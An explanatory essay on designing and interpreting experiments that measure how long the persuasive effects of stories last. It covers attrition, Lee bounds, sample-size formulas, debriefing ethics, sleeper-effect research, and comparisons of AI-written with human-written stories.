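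It helps to lose unreliable participants early. Researchers can do this by randomly assigning stories only to people who have completed the baseline survey, since people who quit before assignment can't make the groups differ. In the surveys that Broockman and colleagues ran, about 7 percent of the people invited answered the first online questionnaire, but about 75 percent of those answered the next one. Extra steps do make some participants drop out, and *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that the usual claims about how much baseline measurement improves precision assume that it doesn't reduce the sample.

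Researchers can partly correct for participants who still go missing by reweighting those who return. Suppose 80 percent of people who trust hospitals return for the follow-up, but only 40 percent of those who distrust them do. Researchers can count each trusting returner as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people and each distrustful one as 1/0.4 = 2.5, which restores the original mix. This works if the distrustful people who return are similar to those who don't, which researchers can't confirm from the data.

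Researchers can also make a pessimistic assumption about participants who don't return. When Lin and colleagues recalculated their slope as if all of these participants, about 16 percent of the total, had gone back to their original opinion, it fell from 0.34 to 0.25.

Lee bounds, which the economist David Lee proposed in 2009, require weaker assumptions than reweighting. They give a range for the effect instead of a single figure. Suppose ten people read the kidney story and eight return, while ten read the control story and six return. Their ratings of organ donation at the follow-up are:

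- Kidney story: 30, 42, 48, 54, 60, 66, 72, 84 (average 57)
- Control story: 34, 46, 50, 54, 60, 68 (average 52)

The apparent effect is 5 points, but two of the eight kidney-story readers presumably came back only because of the story, and we can't tell which two. If they gave the two highest ratings, the other six average 50 and the effect is −2; if they gave the two lowest, the average is 64 and the effect is 12. The effect among people who would return after either story is between −2 and 12 points, before allowing for sampling error. The method assumes that everyone who would have returned after the control story would also have returned after the kidney story.

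The bounds on an effect can be wide even in good studies. If 62 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other return, and ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, the bounds lie about 1.9 points either side of the apparent effect, so an apparent effect of 2 points could be close to zero. Adjusting the ratings for baseline attitudes first narrows the bounds to about 1.1 points either side if the baseline correlates at 0.8 with the follow-up. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, re-surveyed participants in September 2026, recalculated the immediate effects for those who returned, and checked their main comparison with both reweighting and bounds.

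### How many people to recruit

The usual target is an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the 5 percent significance level. For two groups of equal size, that requires

n per group = 15.68 × variance / effect²

The number 15.68 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. If the true effect is 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, the estimate has an 80 percent chance of being significant. The 2 is needed because both groups' averages are uncertain.

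With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting an immediate effect of 13 points takes about 58 people per group, but detecting a delayed effect of 2 points takes 2,450, or 42 times as many. Researchers who plan a study around the immediate effect will almost certainly have too few people for the follow-up. If they then find no significant effect, they can't conclude that it has gone.

A baseline measurement reduces the required number by a factor of 1 − ρ², where ρ is its correlation with the follow-up. For a delayed effect of 2 points, this gives approximately:

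| Correlation of baseline with follow-up | People needed per group at follow-up | People to recruit per group if 60% return |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 2,450 | 4,083 |
| 0.5 | 1,838 | 3,063 |
| 0.8 | 882 | 1,470 |
| 0.9 | 466 | 776 |

Combining the answers to several questions can raise this correlation a lot, because the random errors partly cancel out. In the abortion experiment, Broockman and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.5 for single questions and 0.9 for the combined index. Their last follow-up came five weeks after the visits, and opinions on abortion may be unusually settled, so 0.9 is probably optimistic for organ donation over six months. *Optimal Data Collection for Randomized Control Trials* (2016) describes another approach, from a 2012 paper by McKenzie, which is to average two or three follow-ups taken close together. Averaging follow-ups months apart would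 hide the fading that the study is meant to measure.

Broockman and colleagues put all of this into one formula for an experiment with a control contact:

variance of the estimated effect = 4 × variance × (1 − ρ²) / (N × A × R)

N is the number of people in both groups together, A is the share who receive the message, and R is the share of those recipients who answer the follow-up. With 2,940 people who all read their story, a 60 percent return rate and a correlation of 0.8, the estimated effect has a variance of 0.51 and a standard error of 0.71 points. An effect of 2 points is then 2.8 standard errors, the size needed for 80 percent power. If only half the people open the story, the researchers need 5,880 people.

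Broockman and colleagues estimate that a typical American canvassing experiment with two follow-ups could cost over $1 million with a conventional telephone survey, but about $20,000 with online surveys, a baseline measurement, several questions combined into one measure, and a control conversation. A story experiment is unlikely to save 98 percent, because much of that saving comes from not surveying people the canvassers never reached, and nearly everyone in an online reading study sees the text. An experiment that assigns whole villages or towns would need more people than these formulas suggest, because neighbours tend to resemble one another.

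### When to tell participants the truth

Some experiments have to use misleading stories, since researchers also want to know how long harmful persuasion lasts. For example, a story might show doctors letting a registered donor die so that they can take his kidneys. Researchers normally debrief participants at the end of the session, explaining the study's purpose and correcting any falsehoods. A follow-up six months later would then measure the effect of the story plus the correction, but if researchers delay the debriefing until the follow-up, some readers may leave the donor register in the meantime.

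Ethics guidance allows some delay in debriefing. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, researchers must explain any deception as early as is feasible, preferably when a person's participation ends and no later than the end of data collection, and must let people withdraw their data. Researchers may delay other information about a study for scientific or humane reasons, but must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of harm. US federal rules let an ethics board waive parts of informed consent only if several conditions are met, including minimal risk to participants. A six-month delay might be acceptable for a story that makes people slightly more favourable to a museum tax, but it is hard to defend for one that might discourage them from getting medical treatment.

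The simplest solution is to use stories that need no correction. A truthful, openly persuasive story can still change attitudes, and the researchers only have to explain their purpose after the last follow-up. With AI-written stories, they would need to check every version for invented facts before anyone reads it. This doesn't help researchers who are studying falsehoods, who could instead:

- tell people when they sign up that the study will withhold some details until it ends, at the risk of making them suspicious;
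- correct any dangerous claim immediately and say nothing about the story's wider purpose, accepting that they are then studying a corrected story;
- randomly assign some readers to an immediate correction and others to a later one, which shows how much of the effect survives correction but still leaves some people misinformed for a while;
- use a follow-up of days instead of months for the riskier stories.

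Researchers should send the final explanation to everyone who read the story, including people who stopped answering, who would otherwise never receive the correction. A late correction may still leave part of the story's effect in place, so an efficient design that exposes fewer people also has ethical value. Broockman and colleagues imagine a researcher who puts the social cost of each attempted persuasive phone call at $10. That adds about $2.3 million to the cost of the conventional experiment and about $10,000 to the cost of the efficient one.

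### Signs of an unreliable long-run result

- The immediate effect comes from all participants, but the delayed effect comes only from those who returned.
- The researchers give one overall return rate, with no separate rates or baseline attitudes for the returners in each group.
- They report that the story group's attitudes changed over six months, but don't compare the change with a control group's. The news may have moved everybody.
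- They report a persistence ratio without an interval, or for a story whose immediate effect was barely distinguishable from zero.
- They describe an effect as lasting because it did not decline significantly, or as gone because it was no longer significant, in a follow-up too small to show either.
- They debriefed participants before the last measurement.
- They measured many outcomes on several dates, and emphasise the one combination that worked without having named it in advance.

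## What delayed measurement of human-written stories has found

Psychologists first reported a persuasive effect that grew after exposure in the 1940s. Carl Hovland and his colleagues were studying propaganda films that the US Army showed to its soldiers during the Second World War. They asked some soldiers for their opinions five days after a film and others nine weeks after it, and compared them with soldiers who hadn't seen it. The film had a larger effect after nine weeks than after five days, and Hovland called this a sleeper effect. (The first measurement came five days late, so the effect might have started higher, dropped and then partly recovered.)

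### Forgetting who said it

Hovland suspected that people reject a message from a source they distrust, then forget the source but remember the message. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) describes how he and others tested this by attributing the same texts to trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. Texts from trusted sources persuaded more at first and then lost some of their effect, while the effect of texts from distrusted sources held steady or grew slightly. But participants could still name the distrusted source at the follow-up. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed in 1951 that people remember both the source and the message but gradually stop connecting them.

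Pratkanis, Greenwald and their colleagues ran 17 more experiments, published in 1988, and found a sleeper effect mostly when the discrediting information came after the message. They suggested that the message and the discrediting information act like two opposing messages, and that the discrediting information loses its effect faster when people get it last.

Suppose the kidney story raises ratings of organ donation by 10 points, but a note at the end revealing that a transplant company paid for it lowers them by 8. Readers are then 2 points more favourable than the control group. A month later, the story's effect has fallen to 4 points and the note no longer has any effect, so readers are 4 points more favourable. The persistence ratio is 2, even though the story's own effect has shrunk by 60 percent.

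If the note had taken away 13 points, readers would have started 3 points below the control group, and part of the later rise would only have been a recovery from that drop. Kumkale and Albarracín don't count such a recovery as a sleeper effect. Ruling it out requires a control group that got no message, and only about half of the 72 data sets in their meta-analysis had one. They also distinguish an absolute sleeper effect from a relative one, in which a message from a distrusted source holds up better over time than the same message from a trusted source, even if its effect never grows.

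The sleeper effect proved hard to reproduce. Capon and Hulbert (1973) reviewed the existing studies in *The Sleeper Effect* and concluded that it might appear only under restrictive conditions, in groups selected by personality. Thirty years later, Kumkale and Albarracín found that agreement with discredited messages rose by an average of 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations between the first test and the later one, usually a few weeks apart. That is about 2 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, and the 95 percent interval starts just above zero. The discredited-message groups averaged 27 people, too few to reliably detect an effect more than twice as large as the average rise.

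Agreement later rose more when the message was persuasive, when the discrediting information was strong and came after the message, and when people were able and motivated to think about the message. In an experiment that Gruder and colleagues published in 1978, a disclaimer completely cancelled the initial effect of a message about the four-day working week, and agreement later rose by 0.44 standard deviations. A message about a traffic rule seemed to keep some of its effect despite the disclaimer, and agreement with it didn't rise.

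Most of these experiments used written arguments of a page or two. Fiction doesn't fit the conditions that favour a sleeper effect well, because readers of a novel usually know before they start that it is invented, so the reason to discount it comes before the story. A sleeper effect would be more likely if an afterword revealed that a sponsor or an AI system had written the story.

### Falsehoods planted in a story

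The main evidence that fiction itself has a sleeper effect comes from Appel and Richter's *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007). They gave 58 people in Cologne a 19-page story, "The Kidnapping", in which a radical political group appears to take a student prisoner. The characters mention 16 supposed facts about the real world in passing. Each reader got eight true statements and eight false ones, such as that seat belts don't help in a crash or that chocolate makes people lose weight. Half the readers got a version in which the true statements were made false and the false ones true. Another 23 people read a control story of similar length.

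Half of the participants rated their agreement with such statements right after reading, and the other half rated them about two weeks later. All 81 participants came back for the second session, but nobody rated the statements twice. The table shows how far readers of "The Kidnapping" differed from the control group on a nine-point scale. A negative number means that these readers agreed less with the truth than the control group did.

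| | Right after reading | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Topics on which the story was false | −0.34 | −0.61 |
| Topics on which the story was true | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Gap between them | 0.34 | 0.76 |

On a 100-point scale, the falsehoods shifted readers' beliefs by about 4 points immediately and about 8 points after two weeks. Both effects are clearly different from zero, so this is reasonable evidence that a single story can give readers a false belief that lasts two weeks.

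The evidence that the effect grew is much weaker, because only 29 people read "The Kidnapping" for each measurement date. The effect rose by 0.27, from 0.34 to 0.61, but each figure has a standard error of 0.13, so the 95 percent interval for the increase runs from about −0.09 to 0.63. The later effect is 1.8 times the earlier one, with an interval from about 0.8 to 7.4, so moderate fading is also possible. An experiment would need about 105 readers at each date to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase of this size.

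Appel and Richter report that the gap between the false and the true topics grew by a statistically significant amount over time. Testing the gap is reasonable because it cancels out differences in how readers use the scale. However, more than a third of the growth comes from the true topics, where Appel and Richter had predicted no effect.

They also suggest that the false beliefs became firmer. Readers were somewhat less sure of their answers on the false topics right after reading, and about as sure as the control group two weeks later. But the initial drop in certainty was only slightly larger than its standard error, and the change over time wasn't statistically significant.

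Appel and Richter think the effect grows because readers discount what they find in fiction and later forget where they found it. They cite a 2003 study by Marsh and colleagues, in which readers could usually tell which information came from a story when asked shortly after reading it, but were less accurate after a delay such as a week. If they are right, researchers who test people right after reading will understate the story's effect, because that is when readers are best able to discount it. Appel and Richter didn't test this explanation directly, but they propose reminding some readers of the source just before the delayed questions, which should remove the growth if forgetting causes it.

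The explanation also does not fit well with the older research on sleeper effects. Those effects are stronger when the reason for doubt comes after the message, but these readers knew from the start that they were reading fiction. Sleeper effects are also stronger among people who think hard about a message, yet people who enjoy thinking were no more or less affected by the falsehoods in "The Kidnapping".

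Even if the sleeper effect for planted facts were well replicated, it might not apply to attitudes. Few people who read that mental illness is contagious will hear anything more on the question in the next two weeks, so nothing corrects the mistake. But people who have become more favourable to organ donation or immigration will probably come across opposing views, some from their own families.

### Empathy, climate change and conspiracies

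Other researchers have looked for delayed effects of fiction, with mixed results. Bal and Veltkamp (2013), in *How Does Fiction Reading Influence Empathy?*, expected empathy to grow in the week after reading, partly because of Appel and Richter's result. They had 66 Dutch students read either the first part of a Sherlock Holmes story or newspaper articles about riots in Libya and the nuclear disaster in Japan. In another experiment, 97 students read either the first chapter of José Saramago's novel *Blindness* or other newspaper articles. All the students answered seven questions about their concern for other people before reading, right after and a week later.

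Fiction made no significant difference to average empathy in either experiment, immediately or after a week. Bal and Veltkamp instead emphasise that the more a Sherlock Holmes story or *Blindness* absorbed readers emotionally, the more their empathy tended to rise over the week, while the least absorbed readers became less empathic. The pattern differed among newspaper readers, but in the Holmes experiment this difference had only borderline statistical significance. In the *Blindness* experiment, most of the difference came from newspaper readers, whose empathy tended to fall more if the articles had absorbed them.

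Bal and Veltkamp didn't assign absorption at random, and it's not obvious why reading a Sherlock Holmes story for half an hour without becoming absorbed should make anyone less empathetic a week later. A more cautious conclusion is that these texts had no detectable average effect on empathy. The questionnaire also measures a general disposition, which is probably harder to change than an opinion on a topic in the story. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, note that experiments offer few examples of stories changing people's broad values, and that attitude change tends to be specific to the issues in the story.

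A 2020 experiment by Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues on climate fiction is closer to the kidney story, because it measured beliefs and attitudes about the subject of the stories. Reading the stories had small immediate effects that were no longer statistically significant a month later. The effects may have disappeared or only shrunk.

A sleeper effect could also follow a null result, such as the one Nera and colleagues found for *The X-Files*. If viewers dismissed the plot as fiction at the time, they might later remember the conspiracy and forget where they heard of it. There's no evidence that this happened, but comparing answers from before and after viewing can't rule it out.

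### Stories compared with other messages

Individual experiments on stories are mostly too small to measure persistence well, so researchers have combined them. Oschatz and Marker averaged the advantage of stories over non-story messages such as brochures across 14 studies, and found it about as large at follow-up as immediately:

| Outcome | Immediate advantage (d) | Delayed advantage (d) |
|---|---|---|
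| All outcomes | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Attitudes | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Intentions | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Beliefs | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Behaviour | not measured | 0.15 |

The figures for beliefs do not differ significantly from zero, and the figure for behaviour comes from only four studies. Twelve of the 14 studies were about health.

Oschatz and Marker conclude that the effects of stories and other messages fade equally. If so, the stories' advantage stays the same only if both effects shrink by the same amount. If both effects kept the same share of their original size, say 40 percent, the advantage would also shrink to 40 percent, from 0.14 to 0.056. That is just below the 95 percent interval for the delayed advantage, which runs from 0.06 to 0.26.

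The delayed advantage also suggests that, at the follow-up, the stories still had an effect of at least 0.16 compared with no message, unless the brochures had by then turned people against their own message. Given the interval, that minimum could be as low as 0.06.

One of Oschatz and Marker's other results casts doubt on the idea of a steady advantage. They tested whether the advantage depended on how long researchers had waited, which ranged from 1 to 180 days with an average of 62. It was smaller after longer delays, with a slope of −0.002, which they call close to zero. But they recorded the delays in days, so the slope appears to be a daily one. Over 60 days it adds up to

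60 × (−0.002) = −0.12

or three-quarters of the average delayed advantage. A straight line with this slope that passes through 0.16 at 62 days would reach zero at about 142 days.

That line isn't a good forecast either. Extended backwards, it implies an advantage of about 0.28 right after reading, twice what the studies found. The slope also compares different studies, and those with a six-month follow-up may have used weaker stories or harder topics than those with a one-week follow-up. Oschatz and Marker's data support an advantage that lasts for about two months on average. They say it persists for up to six months, but their data don't settle whether any of it remains by then.

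Oschatz and Marker also report that absorption helped to explain the immediate advantage but not the delayed one. This contrast is weak, because absorption's estimated contribution was about 0.01 both times and was statistically significant only the first time, when it accounted for about 7 percent of the story's advantage. Only half of the studies measured involvement in the story, and they estimated a 15 percent chance of detecting a small link between absorption and persuasion. Absorbed readers may still keep more of the effect than other readers, or less.

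### Films, television and radio

Rahmani and colleagues collected 77 experimental comparisons covering 24,380 people. Of these, 63 compared a story with no message or an unrelated one, and 14 compared a story with a non-story message. All the stories were films, television programmes, radio dramas or podcasts, so the averages apply to written fiction only by analogy.

The average effect was 0.268 when researchers measured it immediately and 0.199 when they waited more than a day (in practice, between a week and two years). The difference is not statistically significant, and Rahmani and colleagues conclude that effects can persist for months or even years. But the 95 percent interval for the difference is wide. If the two averages are independent, it runs from a rise of about 0.10 to a fall of about 0.23, which would erase most of the immediate effect.

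Dividing 0.199 by 0.268 gives 0.74, which looks like a persistence ratio but isn't one. The two averages come largely from different experiments, so the comparison could hide fading. Suppose researchers test ten short clips online, with an average effect of 0.15, and never contact the viewers again. They also test ten feature films, whose effect is 0.40 on the day and 0.20 a month later:

| | Immediate effect | Effect after a month |
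|---|---|---|
| Short clips | 0.15 | not measured |
| Feature films | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Average of the available results | 0.275 | 0.20 |

About 73 percent of the effect appears to have survived, but the films have lost half of their effect. This could easily happen in practice, because researchers have more reason to pay for a follow-up when they expect a strong effect.

The mix of experiments can also create the appearance of fading where there is none. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.322 in laboratories and 0.112 in the field, and online experiments almost never had a delayed measurement. Suppose that every laboratory effect is 0.32, every field effect is 0.11, and none of them ever fades. If laboratory experiments provide 80 percent of the immediate results but only 40 percent of the delayed ones, the averages are

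immediate: 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 0.11 = 0.28

delayed: 0.4 × 0.32 + 0.6 × 0.11 = 0.19

These are close to the averages that Rahmani and colleagues found, although I chose the shares for illustration.

Experiments that measure the same story's effect at least twice avoid both problems. Rahmani and colleagues report that the effect declined over time in almost all of these experiments, including ones published after they had finished collecting studies. Some effects were still present more than a year later. These experiments are better evidence about persistence than the two overall averages, and they count against a general sleeper effect for stories. If effects usually grew, as Appel and Richter's title suggests, most of the experiments should have shown an increase. Rahmani and colleagues don't calculate an average rate of decline, so their review doesn't show whether a typical story keeps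 20 percent or 70 percent of its effect after six months.

The setting may matter as much as the delay. The average field effect was about a third of the average laboratory effect, while the average delayed effect was about three-quarters of the immediate one. The field estimate is imprecise, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.30, and field experiments differ from laboratory ones in their stories and audiences. But the Ugandan videos about absent teachers also had a larger effect on people watching alone with an interviewer than on festival audiences. Researchers who measure an effect in a laboratory and correct only for fading would therefore probably overestimate the same film's effect on a public audience months later.

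The Ugandan festival also suggests that fading can stop, or at least become very slow, because the videos' effect on the audience was no smaller after eight months than after two.

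## How AI-written stories are tested against human-written ones

All of those long-run experiments used stories written by people. Their results are a better guide to AI-written stories if both kinds initially affect readers in similar ways. Researchers have compared the two directly, but often measured only what readers thought of the text or how absorbed they were in it.

An AI-written story can differ from a human-written one in its words and in what readers believe about its author. Someone who hears that a language model wrote the kidney story may find it less moving, even if every word is the same.

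### Two texts and two labels

To separate the effects of text and author, researchers can cross two texts with two labels. Half the participants read a human-written story and half read an AI-written one. Within each half, the researchers tell a random half that a person wrote the story and the rest that an AI system did. Suppose the four combinations raise ratings of organ donation by these amounts, compared with a control story:

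| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written text | 10 points | 7 points |
| AI-written text | 11 points | 8 points |

The AI-written text is 1 point more persuasive than the human-written text under either label, and labeling either text as AI-written rather than human-written makes it 3 points less persuasive. An experiment with only truthful labels would compare the human-written text labeled as human (10 points) with the AI-written text labeled as AI (8 points), which would make the AI system look like the less persuasive writer.

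Every participant helps to estimate both the effect of the text and the effect of the label. With 500 people in each of the four groups, each estimate compares 1,000 people with 1,000 others. The design is much weaker at showing whether the label weakens one text more than the other, because that requires comparing two effects.

Two of the four groups get a false label about who wrote the story, and researchers in a long-run study would have to leave it uncorrected until the last follow-up. That delay is easier to defend than it would be for a medical falsehood, because a wrong belief about authorship is fairly harmless.

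### Effects of the text

In three preregistered experiments reported in *Can AI tell good stories?*, Chu and Liu (2024) varied both whether a person or AI wrote a story and which of the two it was labeled as written by. They took human-written stories from earlier social science research and had ChatGPT (GPT-4) write versions from the same materials. In the first and third experiments, readers argued less with the AI-written versions and were similarly absorbed in both. In the second, they argued about equally with both but were less absorbed in the AI-written version. In the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, Chu says that AI is still weaker than people at writing engaging stories, but that difference appeared only in the second experiment.

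The AI-written versions were often as persuasive as the human ones, even though they provoked less counterarguing. This gives little support to the theory that stories persuade by suppressing counterarguments. Chu and Liu mention no later measurement in their abstract, and a similar effect at one point in time doesn't show that the resulting beliefs last equally long.

In *Bot or not* (Judgment and Decision Making, August 2026), Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University found a clearer preference for AI-written stories. They used three stories by published authors and three counterparts by ChatGPT. In the first experiment, 1,682 adults each read one of the six, with a true or false label of who wrote it, and then rated its quality and how absorbing it was. The AI-written stories scored 6 percent higher for quality and 8 percent higher for engagement, according to Il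 Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026), and believing that a person had written them added a further 3 percent. Such ratings are weak evidence of persuasion, for the reasons given earlier.

In two further experiments, 424 and 481 people read one AI-written and one human-written story without labels and guessed which was which. TVN24's *Nie odróżniali tekstów AI od tych napisanych przez ludzi* gives the share of correct answers as 39.9 percent in the first experiment and 52.0 percent in the second. The second result is close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The first is about four standard errors below 50 percent if all 424 people answered, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Those readers probably noticed a difference but mistook the AI-written story for the human one.

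When stories have no authorship labels, readers may still form beliefs about who wrote them, and these beliefs are often wrong. Researchers who use unlabelled stories should therefore ask at the end who readers think wrote them.

TVN24 quotes Weisberg as saying that AI-written texts tend to be clearer and more direct, and that the ones in her study usually stated their main message outright. That could make a persuasive story easier to understand, but also make the intent to persuade more obvious. Quality ratings can't show which effect matters more for attitudes.

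In *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for absorption. They gave 100 German students 50 minutes each to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words on an assigned topic, such as a creative saleswoman. In September 2023, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote a story on each of the same 100 topics. Its stories contained fewer personal pronouns, fewer words about time, space and movement, and more positive emotion.

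The researchers then randomly assigned 380 people to read one of the 200 stories. Readers of the AI-written stories were less absorbed, but didn't find them less novel or entertaining. Using a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed the difference in absorption to the AI-written stories having fewer pronouns, which help establish whose perspective a story takes. But they didn't randomly vary the number of pronouns, and a story with few pronouns may also have thin characters, which could also make it less absorbing. Appel and colleagues measured how readers experienced the stories and did not list attitudes among their outcomes, so the study provides no direct evidence on persuasion.

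These experiments had conflicting results on whether AI-written stories absorb readers more or less than human-written ones. They used different models, topics and human writers, and ChatGPT's stories in *Bot or not* may be better than those GPT-3.5 wrote in 2023. The difference between the human-written stories could explain the conflict only if ordinary readers prefer student stories to published ones.

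### When the label matters

Labeling a story as AI-written has a more consistent effect on how readers experience it. Messingschlager and Appel (2022), in *Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation*, gave people identical human-written stories under different labels. The AI label lowered absorption in stories set in the present by about 0.45 standard deviations, and by less in science fiction. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, in which people judged creative writing more harshly if they believed AI had produced it.

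Results for attitudes and behaviour are more mixed. In Chu and Liu's experiments, the AI label reduced absorption, increased counterarguing and lowered agreement with the beliefs in the story. But Gallegos and colleagues reported in PNAS Nexus in 2026 that labels did not make policy messages less persuasive. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) showed 654 people the same short story, labelled as written by either AI or a human, and asked how much money and work they would give to finish reading it. Participants rated the story lower when it had the AI label, but most would spend as much time and money on it, according to Johnson's *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works* (2025).

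One possible reason for the difference is that readers can check a policy argument without knowing who made it, while a story about waiting for a kidney seems to depend more on its author having lived through something similar. The smaller label effect in science fiction fits this explanation, since human authors haven't lived through the events in those stories either. But Green and Brock found that readers were equally absorbed whether they thought a story was news or fiction, so readers don't seem to need the events to be real, though they may still want an author who knows what such events feel like.

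In *AI vs. Human Voices* (2024), a human voice that corrected myths about COVID-19 vaccines influenced attitudes more than an AI voice did, particularly when the message was a narrative. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of labels, because a synthetic voice may also sound less expressive.

Another possible reason is statistical. Suppose an AI label lowers absorption by 0.45 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of absorption adds 0.3 standard deviations to the attitude (an invented figure). The label then lowers the attitude by

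0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135 standard deviations

It takes about 78 people per label to detect the drop in absorption and about 860 to detect the drop in attitude, so a study could easily find only the drop in absorption.

The label's effect may also change over time. In *Who—or What—Told You?* (2026), Metzger, Bühler and colleagues found that people were poor at remembering whether AI or a human had produced the content they had seen. In the invented table above, the human-written story moved readers by 10 points under the human label and 7 under the AI label. If readers forget the label, both effects might fall to 4 points. The persistence ratio would then be 0.4 under the human label and 0.57 under the AI label, even though both groups end up with the same attitude.

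An AI label could make a story less persuasive at first but matter less over time, which would be a relative sleeper effect. This could happen if readers enjoy the story but discount it because of its author. But if the label makes them pay less attention to the story, they may remember little of it later. Researchers could test this by telling some readers who wrote the story before they read it and others afterward, then questioning both groups again months later.

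### Stories tailored to one reader

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tailoring makes AI-written stories more persuasive, which a comparison between two fixed stories can't show. The participants were American parents with children aged 15 or under. Some gave their child's name, age, gender and location, chose an avatar, and then read two letters written as if from that child in 2050. One letter described life after limited climate action and the other described life after strong climate policies. A second group read similar letters from a stranger, and a third read the same two scenarios as a factual report.

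Both kinds of letter increased empathic concern for future generations compared with the report, but neither detectably increased support for a package of climate policies. The share of parents who gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity was 3 percentage points higher after the stranger's letters and 4 points higher after the child's. Neither difference was statistically significant (intervals of −2 to 9 and −2 to 10 points). Making the letters personal had no clear benefit. The letters also made a good climate future seem less likely, which may have worked against any gain in empathy.

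Parents answered all the questions in a single session that took 14 minutes on average, and decided about the donation at the end. The comparison group read about the same climate scenarios, so the letters and the report could have increased support for the policies equally.

Another problem is that Powdthavee and colleagues analysed only people who had opened both scenarios, as they had planned in advance. Of the 2,422 people who had passed the earlier checks, this left 659 in the report group, 515 in the stranger group and 480 in the child group. If the groups started at about the same size, 82 percent of the report group remained, but only 64 percent of the stranger letter group and 59 percent of the child letter group. The parents who read both letters may have cared more about climate change, or been more patient, than those who read both parts of the report.

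A more interactive system produced larger effects on attitudes, at least on one topic. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people spend about six minutes writing a story about their own life in a possible future. The system wrote an opening using details of their circumstances and suggested how to continue whenever they paused. People could accept or ignore each suggestion.

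In the first experiment, 1,007 Americans took part, and those in the AI group wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. In the second, 894 people took part, and the AI group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read an expert-written story about science funding or satellites, and the other used the same system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows the AI group's advantage in standard deviations:

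| Outcome and topic | Compared with expert-written story | Compared with irrelevant writing |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness of the risk, science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Felt closeness of the risk, satellites | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitude, science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Policy attitude, satellites | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The irrelevant-writing group is the closest equivalent to a control-story group, so the last column is the better measure of the system's effect. The 0.10 for science funding was not statistically significant. Subtracting the columns gives a rough effect for the expert-written story of −0.06 for science funding and 0.13 for satellites. The system's small advantage over the expert story on science funding therefore came partly from an expert story that didn't persuade readers on average.

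Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the effect on attitudes depends on the topic, and people who knew less about science funding did change their attitudes more. But between the experiments, the researchers also replaced two attitude questions with a more detailed set of seven, partly because answers to the first two had barely changed, so some of the difference between topics may come from better measurement.

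The design also can't separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of writing. No group wrote an equally detailed story about a stranger's delayed appointment, or read a finished personal story without helping to write it. The expert-written story on science funding was about a girl whose cancer treatment worked, so its plot also differed. People may remember a story they helped write for longer than one they only read, but testing that would require a later follow-up, which the abstract doesn't mention.

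AI can also combine many people's experiences into one story. For *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) turned 2,480 comments from a dispute over school boundaries into 124 first-person stories, which people reviewed and edited. In their experiment, stories built mainly on experiences produced more respect and trust than stories built mainly on opinions but, as with the climate letters, didn't change views on policy, in this case diversity in education.

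### Why one story per author isn't enough

Suppose three AI-written versions of the kidney story raise ratings by 5, 8 and 11 points, and three human-written versions do the same. Both kinds of author are equally persuasive on average. A researcher who picks one story of each kind at random could get any of nine pairs. The AI-written story is more persuasive in three pairs, the human-written story is more persuasive in three, and the other three are ties. The researcher therefore has a two-thirds chance of finding a difference between the two stories, even with perfect measurement.

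More readers don't solve this problem, because they only improve the estimate for those two stories. The uncertainty about AI and human authors in general depends on both the number of stories and the number of readers:

variance of the estimated difference = 2 × story variance / k + 2 × reader variance / n

Here k is the number of stories by each kind of author and n is the number of people who read them. If the stories' effects have a standard deviation of 3 points and readers' attitudes have one of 25, the standard error of the difference is:

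| Stories by each kind of author | 1,000 readers for each kind | 10,000 readers for each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 points | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 1.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |

When a study compares one AI-written story with one human-written story, recruiting ten times as many readers barely improves the test of whether AI or human authors are more persuasive. It can even make a false conclusion more likely, because researchers often calculate significance as if only the readers varied and the stories were fixed. If AI and human authors are equally persuasive on average, such a test would still find a significant difference in about 62 percent of experiments with 1,000 readers per story and 87 percent of those with 10,000.

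A simple remedy is to calculate the average attitude for each story's readers and then compare the story averages. Researchers can also use a multilevel model, which estimates the variation between stories and between readers together. Both need more than a few stories, and the existing experiments differ greatly in how many they used:

| Study | AI-written stories | Human writers | Participants |
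|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and Liu | 3 | Writers of earlier research materials | More than 2,000 |
| *Bot or not*, first experiment | 3 | Published authors | 1,682 |
| Appel and colleagues, reading experiment | 100 | Students | 380 |

The study with the fewest readers has by far the best sample of stories. It has only about two readers per story, which is too few to identify the best stories but enough to estimate an average across all of them. Giving human and AI authors the same prompt also lets researchers compare the two stories on each topic, which removes much of the variation between topics.

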